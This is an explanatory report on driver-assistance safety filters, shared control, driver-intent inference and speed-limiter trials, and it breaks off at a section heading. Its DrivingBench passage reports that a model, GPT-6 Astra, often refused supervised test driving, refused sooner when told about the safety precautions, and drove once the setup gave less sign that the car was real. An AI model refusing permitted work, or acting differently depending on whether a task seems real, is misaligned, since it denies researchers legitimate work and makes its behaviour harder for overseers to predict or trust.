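A safety filter needs a way to judge the driver's input, a fallback that can keep the car safe, and a rule for when and how to intervene, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. The conventional rule is to let an input through if the fallback could still keep the car safe afterwards. Otherwise, the filter discards the input and applies the fallback.

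In the earlier example of the car approaching a stopped lorry, a conventional filter would do nothing for 1.3 seconds and then brake as hard as it could.

This rule leaves the driver free for as long as possible, but the takeover is abrupt and can repeat. A moment of hard braking makes the car just barely safe again, so the filter returns control to a driver who is still accelerating, and then has to brake again. Wang, Cohen and colleagues warn that this switching can make the car's motion erratic.

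### Scoring how safe an action is

The racing filter's score, Q(x, u), depends on the car's state x, which includes its position and speed, and on an action u, a combination of steering and pedal inputs. The score estimates the smallest margin the car would have if it took that action now and drove as safely as possible afterwards. A negative score means that if the car takes that action, it will leave the track or hit something whatever it does next.

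The score of the best available action is the value of the state:

V(x) = max Q(x, u), over all actions u

The network learned these scores by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its estimates based on the results. It needed no equations for the tyres or suspension, because the simulator supplied the result of each action.

A conventional filter accepts the driver's action if its Q is at least zero and otherwise applies the fallback. It therefore treats an action that leaves a margin of 10 centimetres the same as one that leaves 10 metres.

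### Limiting how fast the margin can shrink

A control barrier function is a number, h, that is zero or more while the car is safe and may fall only in proportion to how much of it is left:

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

Under this condition, h can drop quickly when the car is far from danger but hardly at all when h is near zero. A filter that enforces it therefore starts correcting early and becomes firmer as the danger gets closer.

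Choosing a good h is difficult. Suppose an engineer uses the distance to a wall as h and sets γ at 0.5 per second. The condition then caps the speed at half the distance, which is 20 metres per second at 40 metres and 5 at 10 metres. A car travelling at the cap 40 metres away has to brake at 10 metres per second squared to stay within it as the car approaches the wall, but the car in the lorry example can only manage 6. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, call such filters myopic because they use only the present state.

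Oh and colleagues use the learned value as the barrier, since it already takes the future into account. Their condition is:

Q(x, u) ≥ γ·V(x), with γ = 0.7

The driver's action must preserve at least 70% of the best margin still available. A larger γ makes this condition stricter, but it makes the condition in the previous formula looser. If the scores are exact, a best margin of 2 metres can fall no lower than 1.4 metres after one step, 0.98 after two and 0.69 after three, and the margin never reaches zero.

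The limit applies to each step, so its strictness depends on how often the filter runs. At ten steps a second, a distance of 2 metres could still shrink to about 6 centimetres within a second.

When the driver's action is unacceptable, the filter tests 2,000 points on a straight line between that action and the fallback. Of the points that meet the condition, it applies the one closest to the driver's action, which is a form of minimal intervention.

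The following numbers are illustrative. A driver approaches a bend with the accelerator fully pressed, and the fallback is full braking. Assume that Q rises evenly as the action moves from full acceleration to full braking.

| | Early in the approach | Later in the approach |
|---|---|---|
| Best margin, V | 2.0 m | 0.5 m |
| Margin with the driver's action, Q | 0.8 m | −0.1 m |
| Margin required, 0.7 × V | 1.4 m | 0.35 m |
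| Conventional filter | Does nothing | Brakes fully |
| New filter | Moves halfway to the fallback, so the car coasts | Moves three-quarters of the way, so the car brakes at half strength |

With the new filter, the car would probably never reach the later state, because the filter would already have taken the driver's power away.

The search is quick, but the nearest safe point on the line may not be the nearest safe action overall. If the fallback both brakes and steers, the filter adds some of each, even when a little steering would have been enough. Once V is negative, the filter can only use the fallback, because no action can meet the condition when 70% of V is greater than V itself.

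### Eighty-three drivers in a simulator

The study used Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator popular with serious drivers. Oh and colleagues divided the participants into groups of 29, 29 and 25. One group drove without assistance, one with a conventional last-resort filter and one with the new filter. Everyone drove three sessions on a track with one computer-controlled opponent.

Driving was safer with the new filter than with no assistance, and the new filter was at least as robust as the conventional one. In *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, a Princeton account of the study, d'Oleire Uquillas puts the new filter's failures at close to zero. However, the filter did not significantly reduce collisions with the opponent. The improvement therefore seems to have come mainly from keeping cars on the track, although collisions may have been too rare for a study of this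 size to detect a difference.

People who drove with the new filter felt more in control and more satisfied than those who drove with the conventional one, and their driving was smoother, with less jerk. Compared with no assistance, the new filter increased satisfaction without reducing comfort or the sense of control.

Oh and colleagues report averages and significance levels but no standardised effect sizes, so it is hard to say how large these differences in opinion were. They do show how differently the two filters behaved:

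| | New filter | Conventional filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent intervening | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average size of a correction | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The new filter intervened about 50% more often, but its corrections were 40% smaller on average. Multiplying frequency by average size gives 0.056 for the new filter and 0.060 for the conventional one. If the average covers only the moments when a filter intervened, both filters changed the drivers' inputs by nearly the same total amount, and the new one spread the changes out more.

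So people felt more in control of the car that overrode them for longer. This is good for comfort, but suggests that drivers may not know how much of their driving is their own. Oh and colleagues also raise the possibility of over-reliance. Each participant experienced only one condition, so none could compare the two filters directly.

### What a learned score can guarantee

If the scores were exact, a car that started in a safe state would stay in one. A neural network only approximates them, so, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues point out, a learned certificate does not guarantee this.

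If the network scores an action too low, the filter may interfere for no reason, but a score that is too high can let through an action that leads to a crash. *ConDR* (2026) describes a way of training the network to err on the low side, which should produce fewer missed dangers but more unnecessary corrections.

Many errors occur because random training data contains few states from which a car can only just stay on the track, and the filter has to be accurate in those states. Dallas and colleagues calculated paths that barely avoid leaving the track and trained their network on them. With a small network and little training, this reduced the failure rate from 66% to 30%. Longer training reduced it to 8%. Ordinary random sampling could produce a network that classified far too much of the track as safe.

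Researchers can also check a network after training it. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which compares a network's estimates with actual outcomes to derive a statistical bound on the error. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and applies to conditions like those in the test runs. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which a learned Q is certain to be safe.

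*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for states a neural network wrongly classifies as safe and uses them to retrain it. The filter had no safety violations in races with a real autonomous car, though no person was driving.

Without such checks, the best evidence is a long series of trials. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated races of small-scale cars for each of several filters. One filter used the same kind of condition as Oh and colleagues' and aimed only to avoid failure. It kept the car safe in 98.2% of races. A two-lap race took about 111 seconds on average, so the filter failed roughly once every 1.7 hours of racing.

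The condition can only protect what the score measures. Another filter with the same kind of intervention used a score that also rewarded getting ahead of the opponent, and it was safe in only 56.8% of races.

### From the track to the road

Dallas and colleagues tested their filter on a real car with a human driver, on an oval whose bends had a 12-metre radius. The filter let the driver reach 13.5 metres per second on the straights and slowed the car to 9.7 before the bends. Taking the bends at 9.7 metres per second requires a sideways acceleration of about 8 metres per second squared. At 13.5 it would be about 15, or one and a half times gravity, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide.

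The car stayed on the track throughout. In one bend the driver steered too little, and in a simulation of the same inputs without the filter, the car ended up off the track. The filter changed the angle of the front wheels by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees), nearly the whole steering range of 0.71 radians, so even the smallest sufficient correction can be very large.

A filter can also work when someone is trying to defeat it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a modified F-16 fighter jet in 14 scenarios over five flights. The filter enforced limits on altitude, acceleration and where the jet could fly. As the jet approached a limit, the filter gradually mixed the pilot's command with a manoeuvre that returned the jet to level flight. The jet never exceeded a limit, even when the pilot tried to make it do so.

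These limits were fixed and known in advance, as are the edges of a racetrack. In Oh and colleagues' study, the weather was ideal and the only other car was not trying to cause trouble. A racing driver also wants to be close to the limit and has an empty run-off area. On a high street, the safety margin depends on whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, and nobody can compute that from the shape of the road.

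Other road users also expect a driver to do more than avoid hitting them. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) replaced the human-driven vehicles recorded at a real roundabout with simulated automated ones that used a barrier filter. None of them collided. But the filter took no account of right of way, so where a human driver had stopped for three seconds to let another vehicle pass, an automated one drove into the gap. The test did not include pedestrians.

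The racing study is good evidence that drivers prefer early, small corrections to late, large ones, but much weaker evidence about how many accidents such a filter would prevent on a road.

### When the automation is the unsafe partner

The racing filter is built to correct a human driver, but if a correction is wrong, the filter will apply it just as firmly.

The earlier *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2021) instead proposed shifting authority to the driver when an automated car's steering or acceleration has partly failed. The system predicts where the faulty command will take the car over the next half second and rates the risk of leaving the safe area or hitting another vehicle. As the risk grows, it lowers the automation's maximum authority, and the driver has to supply the rest of the control.

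They simulated a fault that gradually added 0.3 radians (17 degrees) to the steering and another that added 3 metres per second squared to the acceleration. The car kept to its lane during the steering fault. It finished the bend during the acceleration fault, and its speed fluctuated only briefly.

But both cases used a formula in place of a human driver. Huang and colleagues had fitted it to five people making lane changes, and it began correcting the automation with a lag of 0.2 seconds. Real drivers may not be paying attention when the automation needs correcting. In the 2008 sidestick trial, all five people using full automation left the road when it failed in a curve.

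The method also assumes that the automation still computes the right command. When a command is badly wrong, the system replaces it with a reduced version of the one the automation had computed. This helps if the steering motor is faulty, but not if the camera system misidentifies a shadow as the edge of the road.

### Limits that move with the fault

Some systems decide how much to help by monitoring the person's workload or trust, or how far the person and the automation agree. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) point out a weakness in this approach, which is that the automation influences the same quantities that are supposed to keep it in check.

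A lane-keeping system might, for example, be allowed to act as long as the driver's steering effort stays within 20% of its recent average. If a faulty motor slowly starts to pull to the right, the driver pushes back, so the average rises and the permitted range rises with it. The fault can then grow for a long time without the driver's effort crossing the limit, which Uzun and Yildiz call safety drift.

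They mention the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a system acting on faulty sensor data repeatedly pushed the nose down. That is a good example of automation overpowering pilots, but not of drift, because the system's authority was fixed.

Their remedy is to calculate the limits from a simulated pilot who flies without any help. The simulation starts from the aircraft's actual state when the assistance switches on, and then runs separately:

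dx̄/dt = A·x̄ + B·r

Here x̄ is the state of the simulated aircraft and pilot, r is the pitch angle the pilot is trying to follow, and A and B describe how the aircraft and pilot respond. The formula has no term for the automation, so a fault in the automation cannot affect x̄. In the model, any difference between the real state and x̄ must come from the assistance.

The filter then keeps the difference between the real and simulated states small, and keeps the pilot's workload within a range based on the simulated pilot's. Workload here means the square of the pilot's control input plus the square of its rate of change. The range has a lower bound because a pilot with too little to do can lose track of the situation.

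Within those limits, the filter applies the assistance closest to what the automation proposed. Zero assistance is always within the limits, so the filter always has a solution. The racing filter does the reverse, trimming the driver's input and using software as the fallback.

Uzun and Yildiz tested the method on a simulated F-16 whose pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle. The pilot flew alone for ten seconds before the assistance switched on. They tried normal assistance and four faults. The table gives the change in tracking error from when the pilot flew alone, so a negative number is an improvement.

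| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter | Time the filter was active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −30.2% | −12.9% | 57.7% |
| Drifting steadily further off | +13.8% | +0.9% | 100% |
| Frozen at one command | +7.5% | −0.5% | 100% |
| Reversed, opposing the pilot | +61.9% | +11.1% | 67.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% | 97.2% |

The filter removed most of the harm in every case. With the amplified fault, the results were even better than with the pilot alone, probably because the command was still in the right direction and the filter reduced it to a useful size. The reversed command still did some harm because the limits allow a little assistance, whether it helps or hurts.

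In the drifting case, Uzun and Yildiz also ran their earlier method, which calculated the workload range from the assisted flight. Unlike the new range, which stayed fixed, that range moved with the fault and continued to allow the growing command.

This protection also removed more than half the benefit of assistance that was working properly. The loss would be greater if the driver were the one making the mistake. Emergency braking is very different from what the driver would have done alone, so a filter that limits such differences would suppress it. A car would need some exception for emergencies, but a faulty system could then trigger that exception.

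These simulations again used a formula as the pilot, and the simulated copy used the same formula, so the two matched perfectly. A real pilot would differ from the copy even without a fault. A gust of wind would also move the real aircraft but not the simulated one, and the filter would attribute the difference to the automation.

The method also needs the pilot's goal as an input, which in the simulation was a known curve. A car would have to infer from the driver's behaviour whether they meant to stay in the lane, overtake or turn off.

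## Assistants that infer what the driver is trying to do

A driver who steers gently to the left may be starting to overtake or falling asleep. The steering angle can be the same in both cases, but an overtaking driver needs help to finish the lane change, and a drifting driver needs help to get back into the lane. If the left lane is empty, neither movement would cause a collision, so a filter that checks only for collisions would not intervene in either case.

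Some cars on sale rely on the turn signal to tell a deliberate lane change from an unintended drift. According to Kia's *Lane Keeping Assist (LKA)*, a page from its owner's manual, signalling a lane change cancels the assistance, and the car may steer if the driver changes lanes without signalling. The system therefore can't distinguish a driver who forgets to signal from one who has passed out. *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, attributes a third of lane-drift crashes to incapacitation.

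Researchers have tried to infer the driver's aim from the driving itself. *Intention-Based Lane Changing and Lane Keeping Haptic Guidance Steering System* (2020) uses a neural network to model when drivers decide to cross the lane line, and adjusts the torque on the steering wheel accordingly. In a driving simulator, the system reduced the risk of accidentally leaving the lane and still supported fast, stable lane changes. The system in *Follow My Lead*, inspired by partner dancing, plans several manoeuvres in parallel, infers which one the driver wants, and helps with the steering, accelerator and brakes.

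Unlike the Trento co-driver, Dream2Assist and SAFe-Copilot first estimate what the driver wants and then decide how to help.

### Dream2Assist: learning to recognise an aim

*Dreaming to Assist* (DeCastro, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes Dream2Assist, a Toyota Research Institute assistant for racing drivers. A driver behind an opponent may want to pass or stay behind, and may prefer the opponent's left or right side. The assistant must infer what the driver wants, because helping with the wrong manoeuvre could make the car crash or spin.

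It does this with a world model, which is a neural network that learns to predict how a situation will develop. Every tenth of a second, the network updates two quantities:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

z_t ~ q(z | h_t, x_t)

Here h_t is a running memory of the drive so far, a_{t−1} is the last action, x_t is what the assistant observes now and z_t is a compressed description of the current situation. From h_t and z_t, the network predicts the reward, whether the run will continue and the driver's aim, ŷ. The memory matters because one steering movement is weak evidence of the driver's aim, and the assistant may learn much more from a second or two of steering and acceleration. The model can also predict ahead without new observations, so the assistant can train on imagined futures 15 steps long.

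The assistant needed many drivers with known aims to learn how drivers with different aims behave. DeCastro and colleagues trained software drivers for this, rewarding some for passing the opponent, some for staying behind and others for keeping to one side of it. They saved copies of these drivers at different stages of training, so the assistant practised with unskilled drivers as well as skilled ones.

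The assistant's own reward has four parts:

r = r_task + r_interv + α_r·r̂*(ŷ) + α_a·‖a_H + a_A − a*(ŷ)‖

The task reward, r_task, penalises collisions and leaving the track, and rewards reaching the finish. The second term penalises large interventions. The third, r̂*(ŷ), is the reward that an expert with the inferred aim would expect in the current situation. If the assistant infers that the driver wants to pass, it earns more for actions that an expert would value when passing, such as a burst of acceleration. The same acceleration may earn less if the assistant later infers that the driver wants to stay behind.

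The last term compares the combined action of the driver (a_H) and the assistant (a_A) with the expert's action, a*. As printed, it rewards the assistant for moving the combined action away from the expert's, so a minus sign is presumably missing. This does not affect the main results, because DeCastro and colleagues set α_a to zero for them.

The car adds the assistant's steering and acceleration to the driver's and limits each total to between −1 and 1. The assistant can therefore cancel a full unsafe input from the driver but can't reverse it. If the driver presses the accelerator fully (+1), the assistant can subtract at most 1, which leaves zero, so the car stops accelerating but doesn't brake.

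### Simulated drivers and real ones

DeCastro and colleagues tested Dream2Assist on two parts of a simulated race track, a 370-metre straight and a 960-metre section with hairpin bends. The opponent replayed a path recorded from a real driver and did not react. The table shows the average change that assistance made for five imperfect software drivers with each aim. A collision ended the run, so −0.2 presumably means 20 fewer collisions per 100 runs.

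| Driver's aim | Hairpins: progress | Hairpins: collisions | Straight: progress | Straight: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | +71.8 m | −0.2 | +6.0 m | −0.1 |
| Stay behind | +60.5 m | +0.1 | +57.8 m | +0.1 |
| Keep left | +54.8 m | 0.0 | +5.0 m | 0.0 |
| Keep right | +27.2 m | −0.2 | −1.1 m | +0.2 |

A similar assistant that did not infer the driver's aim did worse in the hairpins. Drivers who wanted to pass covered 11 metres less with it than they did alone. When drivers had a preferred side, it tended to keep them behind the opponent, which avoided collisions but also prevented overtaking.

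These gains are mostly in distance, which doesn't show that the assistant helped drivers do what they wanted. In the hairpins, drivers who wanted to pass got 72 metres further with Dream2Assist, but their score for passing fell slightly. That fall was well within the variation between drivers, so it may mean nothing, but it doesn't support the idea that the assistant helped them pass. Near-perfect drivers who wanted to pass also did worse with the assistant in the hairpins, making less progress and having more collisions.

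No real person drove with Dream2Assist, but 48 people drove the same sections in a simulator without assistance so that the researchers could see what human drivers try to do. They reported trying to pass in 89% of runs and passed in 70%. Nearly half of all runs included a collision, so there was plenty of room for an assistant to help. Only six of the 48 had a statistically significant preference for passing on one side, which suggests that an assistant has to infer the side each time rather than learn a driver's habit once and rely on it.

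### SAFe-Copilot: comparing plans in words

*SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute that turns both the driver's input and the automation's plan into words. The system then uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to choose what the car should do.

The software sorts pedal pressure into five levels, from "not applied" to "maximum". It classifies steering as left, right or neutral, where neutral means within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of centre. It also includes the car's speed and any information about the driver's attention, such as a glance to the left.

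The automation's plan starts as a path made of points on the road. A very short path becomes "stop", one that goes far enough sideways becomes a left or right turn, and the rest become "drive forward" or "slow down" depending on how far ahead they go.

The model, OpenAI's o3, receives these descriptions with three camera images taken half a second apart. It infers what the driver is probably trying to do, then chooses the driver's plan, the automation's plan or an alternative. In one example, the driver braked hard and glanced left while the automation's plan was to continue at 20 mph. The images showed a fire engine approaching. The model concluded that the driver was probably stopping to give way, and that continuing could be dangerous.

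The model can also merge the driver's plan with the automation's. In another scenario, a car door was open in the lane and the driver steered left around it, across a solid yellow line and towards oncoming traffic. If the car had steered half as far, it could have hit the door. A plan expressed in words can combine the driver's goal with the automation's caution, for example by waiting for the oncoming car to pass and then going round the door. The model allowed the car to cross the line temporarily, provided it moved back afterwards.

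Once the model has chosen a plan, the software carries it out with ready-made manoeuvres such as slowing down or changing lanes. The model has final authority. If it chooses the automation's plan, the driver can press a pedal harder, but this will at most change a word in the description from "strong" to "maximum".

The system can also ask the driver for help when the automation seems unsure. The automation proposes several paths for each camera image, and the software measures how much they differ from one another and how much their average changes from one image to the next:

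u = (α·V_within + β·V_between) / (α + β)

α and β weight the two measures of variation, V_within and V_between. The system asks the driver for input when u passes a threshold. If some paths go left around a skip and others go right, u is high and the system asks. But if every path leads into the skip with high confidence because the software hasn't recognised it, u is low and the system doesn't ask.

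### A mock driver, a survey and a benchmark

Nguyen and colleagues first tested the system with a "mock human", a scripted driver who proposed a correct plan in a fixed share of cases. A plan counted as correct if it avoided collisions and let the car finish its route. In the table, precision is the share of accepted human plans that were correct, and recall is the share of correct human plans that the system accepted.

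| Mock human correct | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 88.2% | 100% |
| 25% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 100% |

The system never rejected a correct plan, but it did accept some wrong ones, and did so more often as the driver became less reliable. With the least reliable driver, one in five of the human plans it accepted was wrong.

The bottom row's figures are inconsistent, however. Perfect recall, 80% precision and 90% accuracy are possible together only if the driver was right 40% of the time, not 25%. The comparison method, a fixed set of rules that was right in about 60% of cases, has a similar problem. Its scores imply that the driver was right about half the time in all three rows, so the two methods probably weren't tested on the same cases. The percentages also look like the results of about 30 cases per row, which is few for a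 system meant to handle rare events.

In the survey, 38 people judged the system's decisions in 40 scenarios. The 92% agreement combines three kinds of answer. Respondents said they would have proposed the same plan in 76.9% of answers, that the system's plan was better than theirs in 8.8%, and that their own plan was better but the system's was acceptable in 6.6%. They called the system's plan unacceptable in 5.3% of answers and were unsure in the rest.

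That is a good result for the model's judgement, but a narrow one. The respondents were 26.5 years old on average, with 3.3 years of driving experience. They saw the same three images and text as the model, so anything those left out was missing for both. They also had time to think, and they were not being overruled while driving. A driver whose plan the car has just rejected may be less likely to agree with it.

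Bench2Drive, a set of simulated driving scenarios, tested the mode in which the automation asks for help. Nguyen and colleagues added SAFe-Copilot to an existing automated driving system called VAD:

| | VAD alone | VAD with SAFe-Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 46.1% | 38.9% |
| Route completion | 65.5% | 74.2% |
| Combined score | 43.7 | 56.0 |

The lower collision rate corresponds to collisions in 70 of the 180 scenarios instead of 83. Many of the improvements came in unusual situations such as roadworks and open car doors, where VAD often stopped indecisively or collided while overtaking.

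But VAD alone received no human input, so some of the improvement may come simply from adding that input rather than from the language model. A comparison in which the driver took over directly would help separate the two effects, which this test doesn't do. The car also still collided in 39% of scenarios, which is far from safe even though the scenarios were difficult.

### When the driver's aim is dangerous

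A driver's aim can be unsafe even if the assistant infers it correctly. Dream2Assist guards against unsafe aims by penalizing collisions and leaving the track, but this penalty is one term in a sum, so a high enough reward for passing can outweigh a small chance of a crash. MIT's planner treats avoiding a collision as a constraint, which no amount of progress can outweigh.

The experiments did not include a driver whose aim was plainly dangerous. The closest case was probably the driver who wanted to keep to the opponent's right on the straight, between the opponent and a concrete barrier. Collisions rose by 0.2 per run with assistance. The variation between drivers was just as large, so the increase may be chance, but one would expect an increase from an assistant that helps people into narrow gaps.

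SAFe-Copilot's mock-human test covers bad plans much more directly, since the system had to reject them. But a plan could count as incorrect just because it left the car stuck, so the scores do not show how many dangerous plans the system accepted. The system also has no separate check on the plan it chooses, which Nguyen and colleagues leave to future work. Without that check, the car carries out the chosen plan even when the model's argument for it is persuasive but mistaken.

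Another difficulty with using a general-purpose model as the judge is that its refusals may not match the danger. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had such models drive a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park, with a person ready to brake. During development, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive at all, and it refused sooner when told about the safety precautions. It drove consistently once the researchers changed the interface and instructions to give less indication that the car was real, although it was still driving a real car.

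### When the car guesses wrong

DeCastro and colleagues tested this by replacing the software driver mid-run with one with the opposite aim. Before the change, Dream2Assist identified the aim correctly more than 90% of the time. Accuracy then dropped sharply and took four to eight seconds to recover. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car covers 120 to 240 metres in that time, which is long enough to complete an overtake or collide. Dream2Assist still did better after the change than the assistant that did not infer aims, even though its training included no such switches.

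Recognising the driver's aim isn't enough either. A simpler assistant without the world model identified aims just as accurately in training (98%), but regularly steered drivers off the track.

Inferring the driver's aim is harder when that aim isn't on the software's list. Suppose the list has only "stay in lane" and "move left", and the driver is heading for a lay-by on the right. The driver's steering might have a probability of one in 10,000 under the first aim and one in a million under the second. By comparing only those two probabilities, the software would calculate a 99% probability that the driver wants to stay in the lane, even though the steering is very unlikely under either aim.

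*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simulated robot arm. The software's model included two goals, and the user moved the arm towards a third. The probability the software assigned to one of the wrong goals quickly rose to 100%. A rule gave the software more control as that probability rose, so the user's share of control fell to zero.

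Their remedy is to ask how well the best aim explains the user's movements, instead of only whether it beats the alternatives:

β = t·k / (2·(λ + C))

user's share of control = min(1, 1/β)

C is how much worse the user's path is than the best path for that goal, t is the number of steps so far, k is the number of dimensions of the input and λ is a constant. If the user moves almost perfectly towards a known goal, C is small and β is large. At β = 4, the user keeps 25% of the control. If no goal fits, β falls below 1 and the user has full control. In the arm example, the user kept full control and reached the unknown goal.

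Giving the driver full control when β is low suits a healthy person with an unusual destination. It is the wrong response to a driver who is drunk or unconscious, whose steering would also produce a low β because it fits no sensible aim. To tell these drivers apart, the car would need other evidence, such as a camera image showing whether the driver's eyes are open.

*Diffusion-SAFE* (Fan and Kennedy, 2025) generates many possible continuations of what the driver is doing, rather than a single guess, and counts the share that would leave the track or hit an obstacle. If 30 out of 100 are unsafe and the threshold is 20%, the system starts to take over, whichever one the driver intended. It then moves gradually from the driver's plan to its own. The handover succeeded in 93% of simulated trials and 87% of trials with a real robotic race car, though the software had an accurate map of the track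 and its obstacles.

Nguyen and colleagues did not measure what SAFe-Copilot does after it misreads a driver. The survey respondents rated its analysis highly, but the survey tested single decisions, not behavior over several seconds. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) points out that the aims vision-language models infer often switch back and forth. A car that switched plans halfway through a lane change could be worse than one that stuck to either plan.

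### When the reasoning is slower than the hazard

Neither set of experiments tested whether the assistant could reason fast enough on a road. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how long o3 took to answer, and a simulator, unlike real traffic, can be paused until the model responds.

Other measurements suggest that the delay would be serious. In *LSRE* (2025), a large vision-language model accessed over the internet took a median of 2.9 seconds to judge whether a scene was risky. In the earlier example of the stopped lorry, the car had to start braking within 1.3 seconds. If it waited 2.9 seconds, it would be 2 metres from the lorry.

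Newer general-purpose models have not removed the problem. When Ramabadran and colleagues tested four of them in September 2026, the median time before each driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. These times include the software around the models, and driving a car takes more steps than choosing between two plans. But even at little more than walking pace, the car with Astra typically travelled about 4 metres between the last image the model received and the command based on it.

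Models built for driving are much faster. *FlashDrive* (2026) cut the time per decision for one such model, with 10 billion parameters, from 717 to 151 milliseconds. At 20 metres per second, a car travels about 3 metres in that time instead of 14. Shorter delays can still matter. In a simulated right turn in *LAVQA* (2025), with a delay of 300 milliseconds or more, the system detected the risk beginning to rise but did not register it as high before the collision.

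*LSRE* avoids the delay by using the large model only in advance, to label examples of risky scenes. A small network trained on those labels runs in the car and takes about 9 milliseconds per decision. It can only recognise the kinds of risk it has learned, so it loses some of the large model's flexibility.

Asking the driver for help is slower still, since the driver has to notice the request, look at the road and decide what to do before the model can process the answer. That can work when the car is stuck behind roadworks, but when a child runs into the road, the car needs something like MIT's planner or the racing filter, which can act within a fraction of a second without knowing what the driver wants.

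## Speed limiters on real roads: what drivers do when they can override

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compares the car's speed with the legal limit and responds if the driver is about to exceed it. It doesn't estimate what the driver wants, and it is about the simplest system that resists an unsafe input. Thousands of people have driven with ISA on public roads, some of them for months. The trials recorded when ordinary drivers chose to override it on their own journeys, which a short simulator session can't do.

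The legal limit is a crude safety constraint. On a street with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit, a limiter would resist a driver going 33 mph past a school at dawn, which may be harmless, but not one going 30 mph there at closing time, which can be dangerous.

### How a limiter works

Most trial systems found the car's position by satellite and looked up the limit on a digital map. Many current cars also read road signs with a camera. Once the car has a limit, it can respond in several ways:

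- It can show the limit and warn the driver by light, sound or vibration.
- It can make the accelerator pedal push back, so that the driver has to press harder to go faster.
- It can reduce engine power at the limit until the driver overrides it.
- It can reduce engine power with no override at all.

In *Executive Summary of Project Results*, Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008) call a system "advisory" if it only warns the driver, "voluntary" if it controls the car but the driver can override it, and "mandatory" if the driver can't override it. A voluntary limiter can still be compulsory equipment.

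Their project at the University of Leeds used a voluntary limiter, which Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007) describe in *Overall Field Trial Results*. As the car approached the limit, a computer calculated how much accelerator would hold it there. The engine then received the smaller of two values:

u = min(u_d, u_lim)

Here u_d is the driver's accelerator input and u_lim is the input that would hold the car at the limit. Suppose the limit is 30 mph and holding that speed on a flat road takes 15% of full accelerator. If the driver presses to 10%, the engine receives 10%, but if the driver presses to 40%, it receives only 15%. The limiter is a minimal intervention because it removes only the input above u_lim.

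The pedal vibrated if the driver pressed it far beyond the permitted level, and the car braked gently if it went more than 2% over the limit. Drivers could override the limiter by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor. The limiter came back on when the speed dropped below the limit again.

### Six months with a limiter

The UK trials ran between 2004 and 2006. Four groups of private motorists and fleet drivers, first around Leeds and then in Leicestershire, took turns using 20 Skoda Fabias. Each person used a car for six months of everyday driving. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. The analysis covers 79 drivers and 570,660 kilometres.

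| Speed limit | Distance over the limit, before | With the limiter | Afterwards | Distance with the limiter overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 43.2% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 13.3% |
| 30 mph | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| 40 mph | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| 50 mph | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% | 7.0% |
| 60 mph | 6.8% | 5.7% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| 70 mph | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% | 16.3% |

The limiter significantly reduced speeding on 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph roads. The 60 mph roads were mostly rural, and bends and traffic already kept most drivers below the limit. The figures for 20 mph roads are unreliable because only half the drivers drove on them, and they made up less than 1% of the distance driven.

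These reductions look small for a device meant to prevent speeding, and overriding only partly explains why. On 30 mph roads, drivers were over the limit for 35% of the distance but overrode the limiter for only 8%, so most of the speeding happened while it was on. The researchers had set it loosely enough for the car to reach the limit uphill, which let it go slightly too fast on the flat. Many drivers also stopped checking the speedometer and relied on the pedal.

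The effect on higher speeds was clearer. On 30 mph roads, the 85th percentile speed (the speed drivers stayed below for 85% of the distance) fell from 34.7 to 32.2 mph, and on 70 mph roads it fell from 78.0 to 73.7 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the reduction on 30 mph roads shortens it by about 14%. Lai and Carsten describe the usual bell-shaped spread of speeds becoming lopsided, with driving bunched at the upper end, in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation ISA deliver*.

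Speeding returned to roughly its old level once the limiter was off. This is good evidence that the limiter had caused the drop, but it also means four months of use did not change most people's habits. Drivers reported less intention to speed at the end of the trial than at the start, but they were more likely to believe speeding would make them feel good.

Lai and colleagues also counted how often drivers braked suddenly and severely, as a sign of near misses. This happened 19 times in 308,320 kilometres with the limiter engaged and 24 times in 242,860 kilometres without it, or about 6 and 10 times per 100,000 kilometres. With so few events, the difference could be due to chance. Drivers also chose when to override, so they may have been driving more calmly when they left the limiter on.

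### Who overrode it, and where

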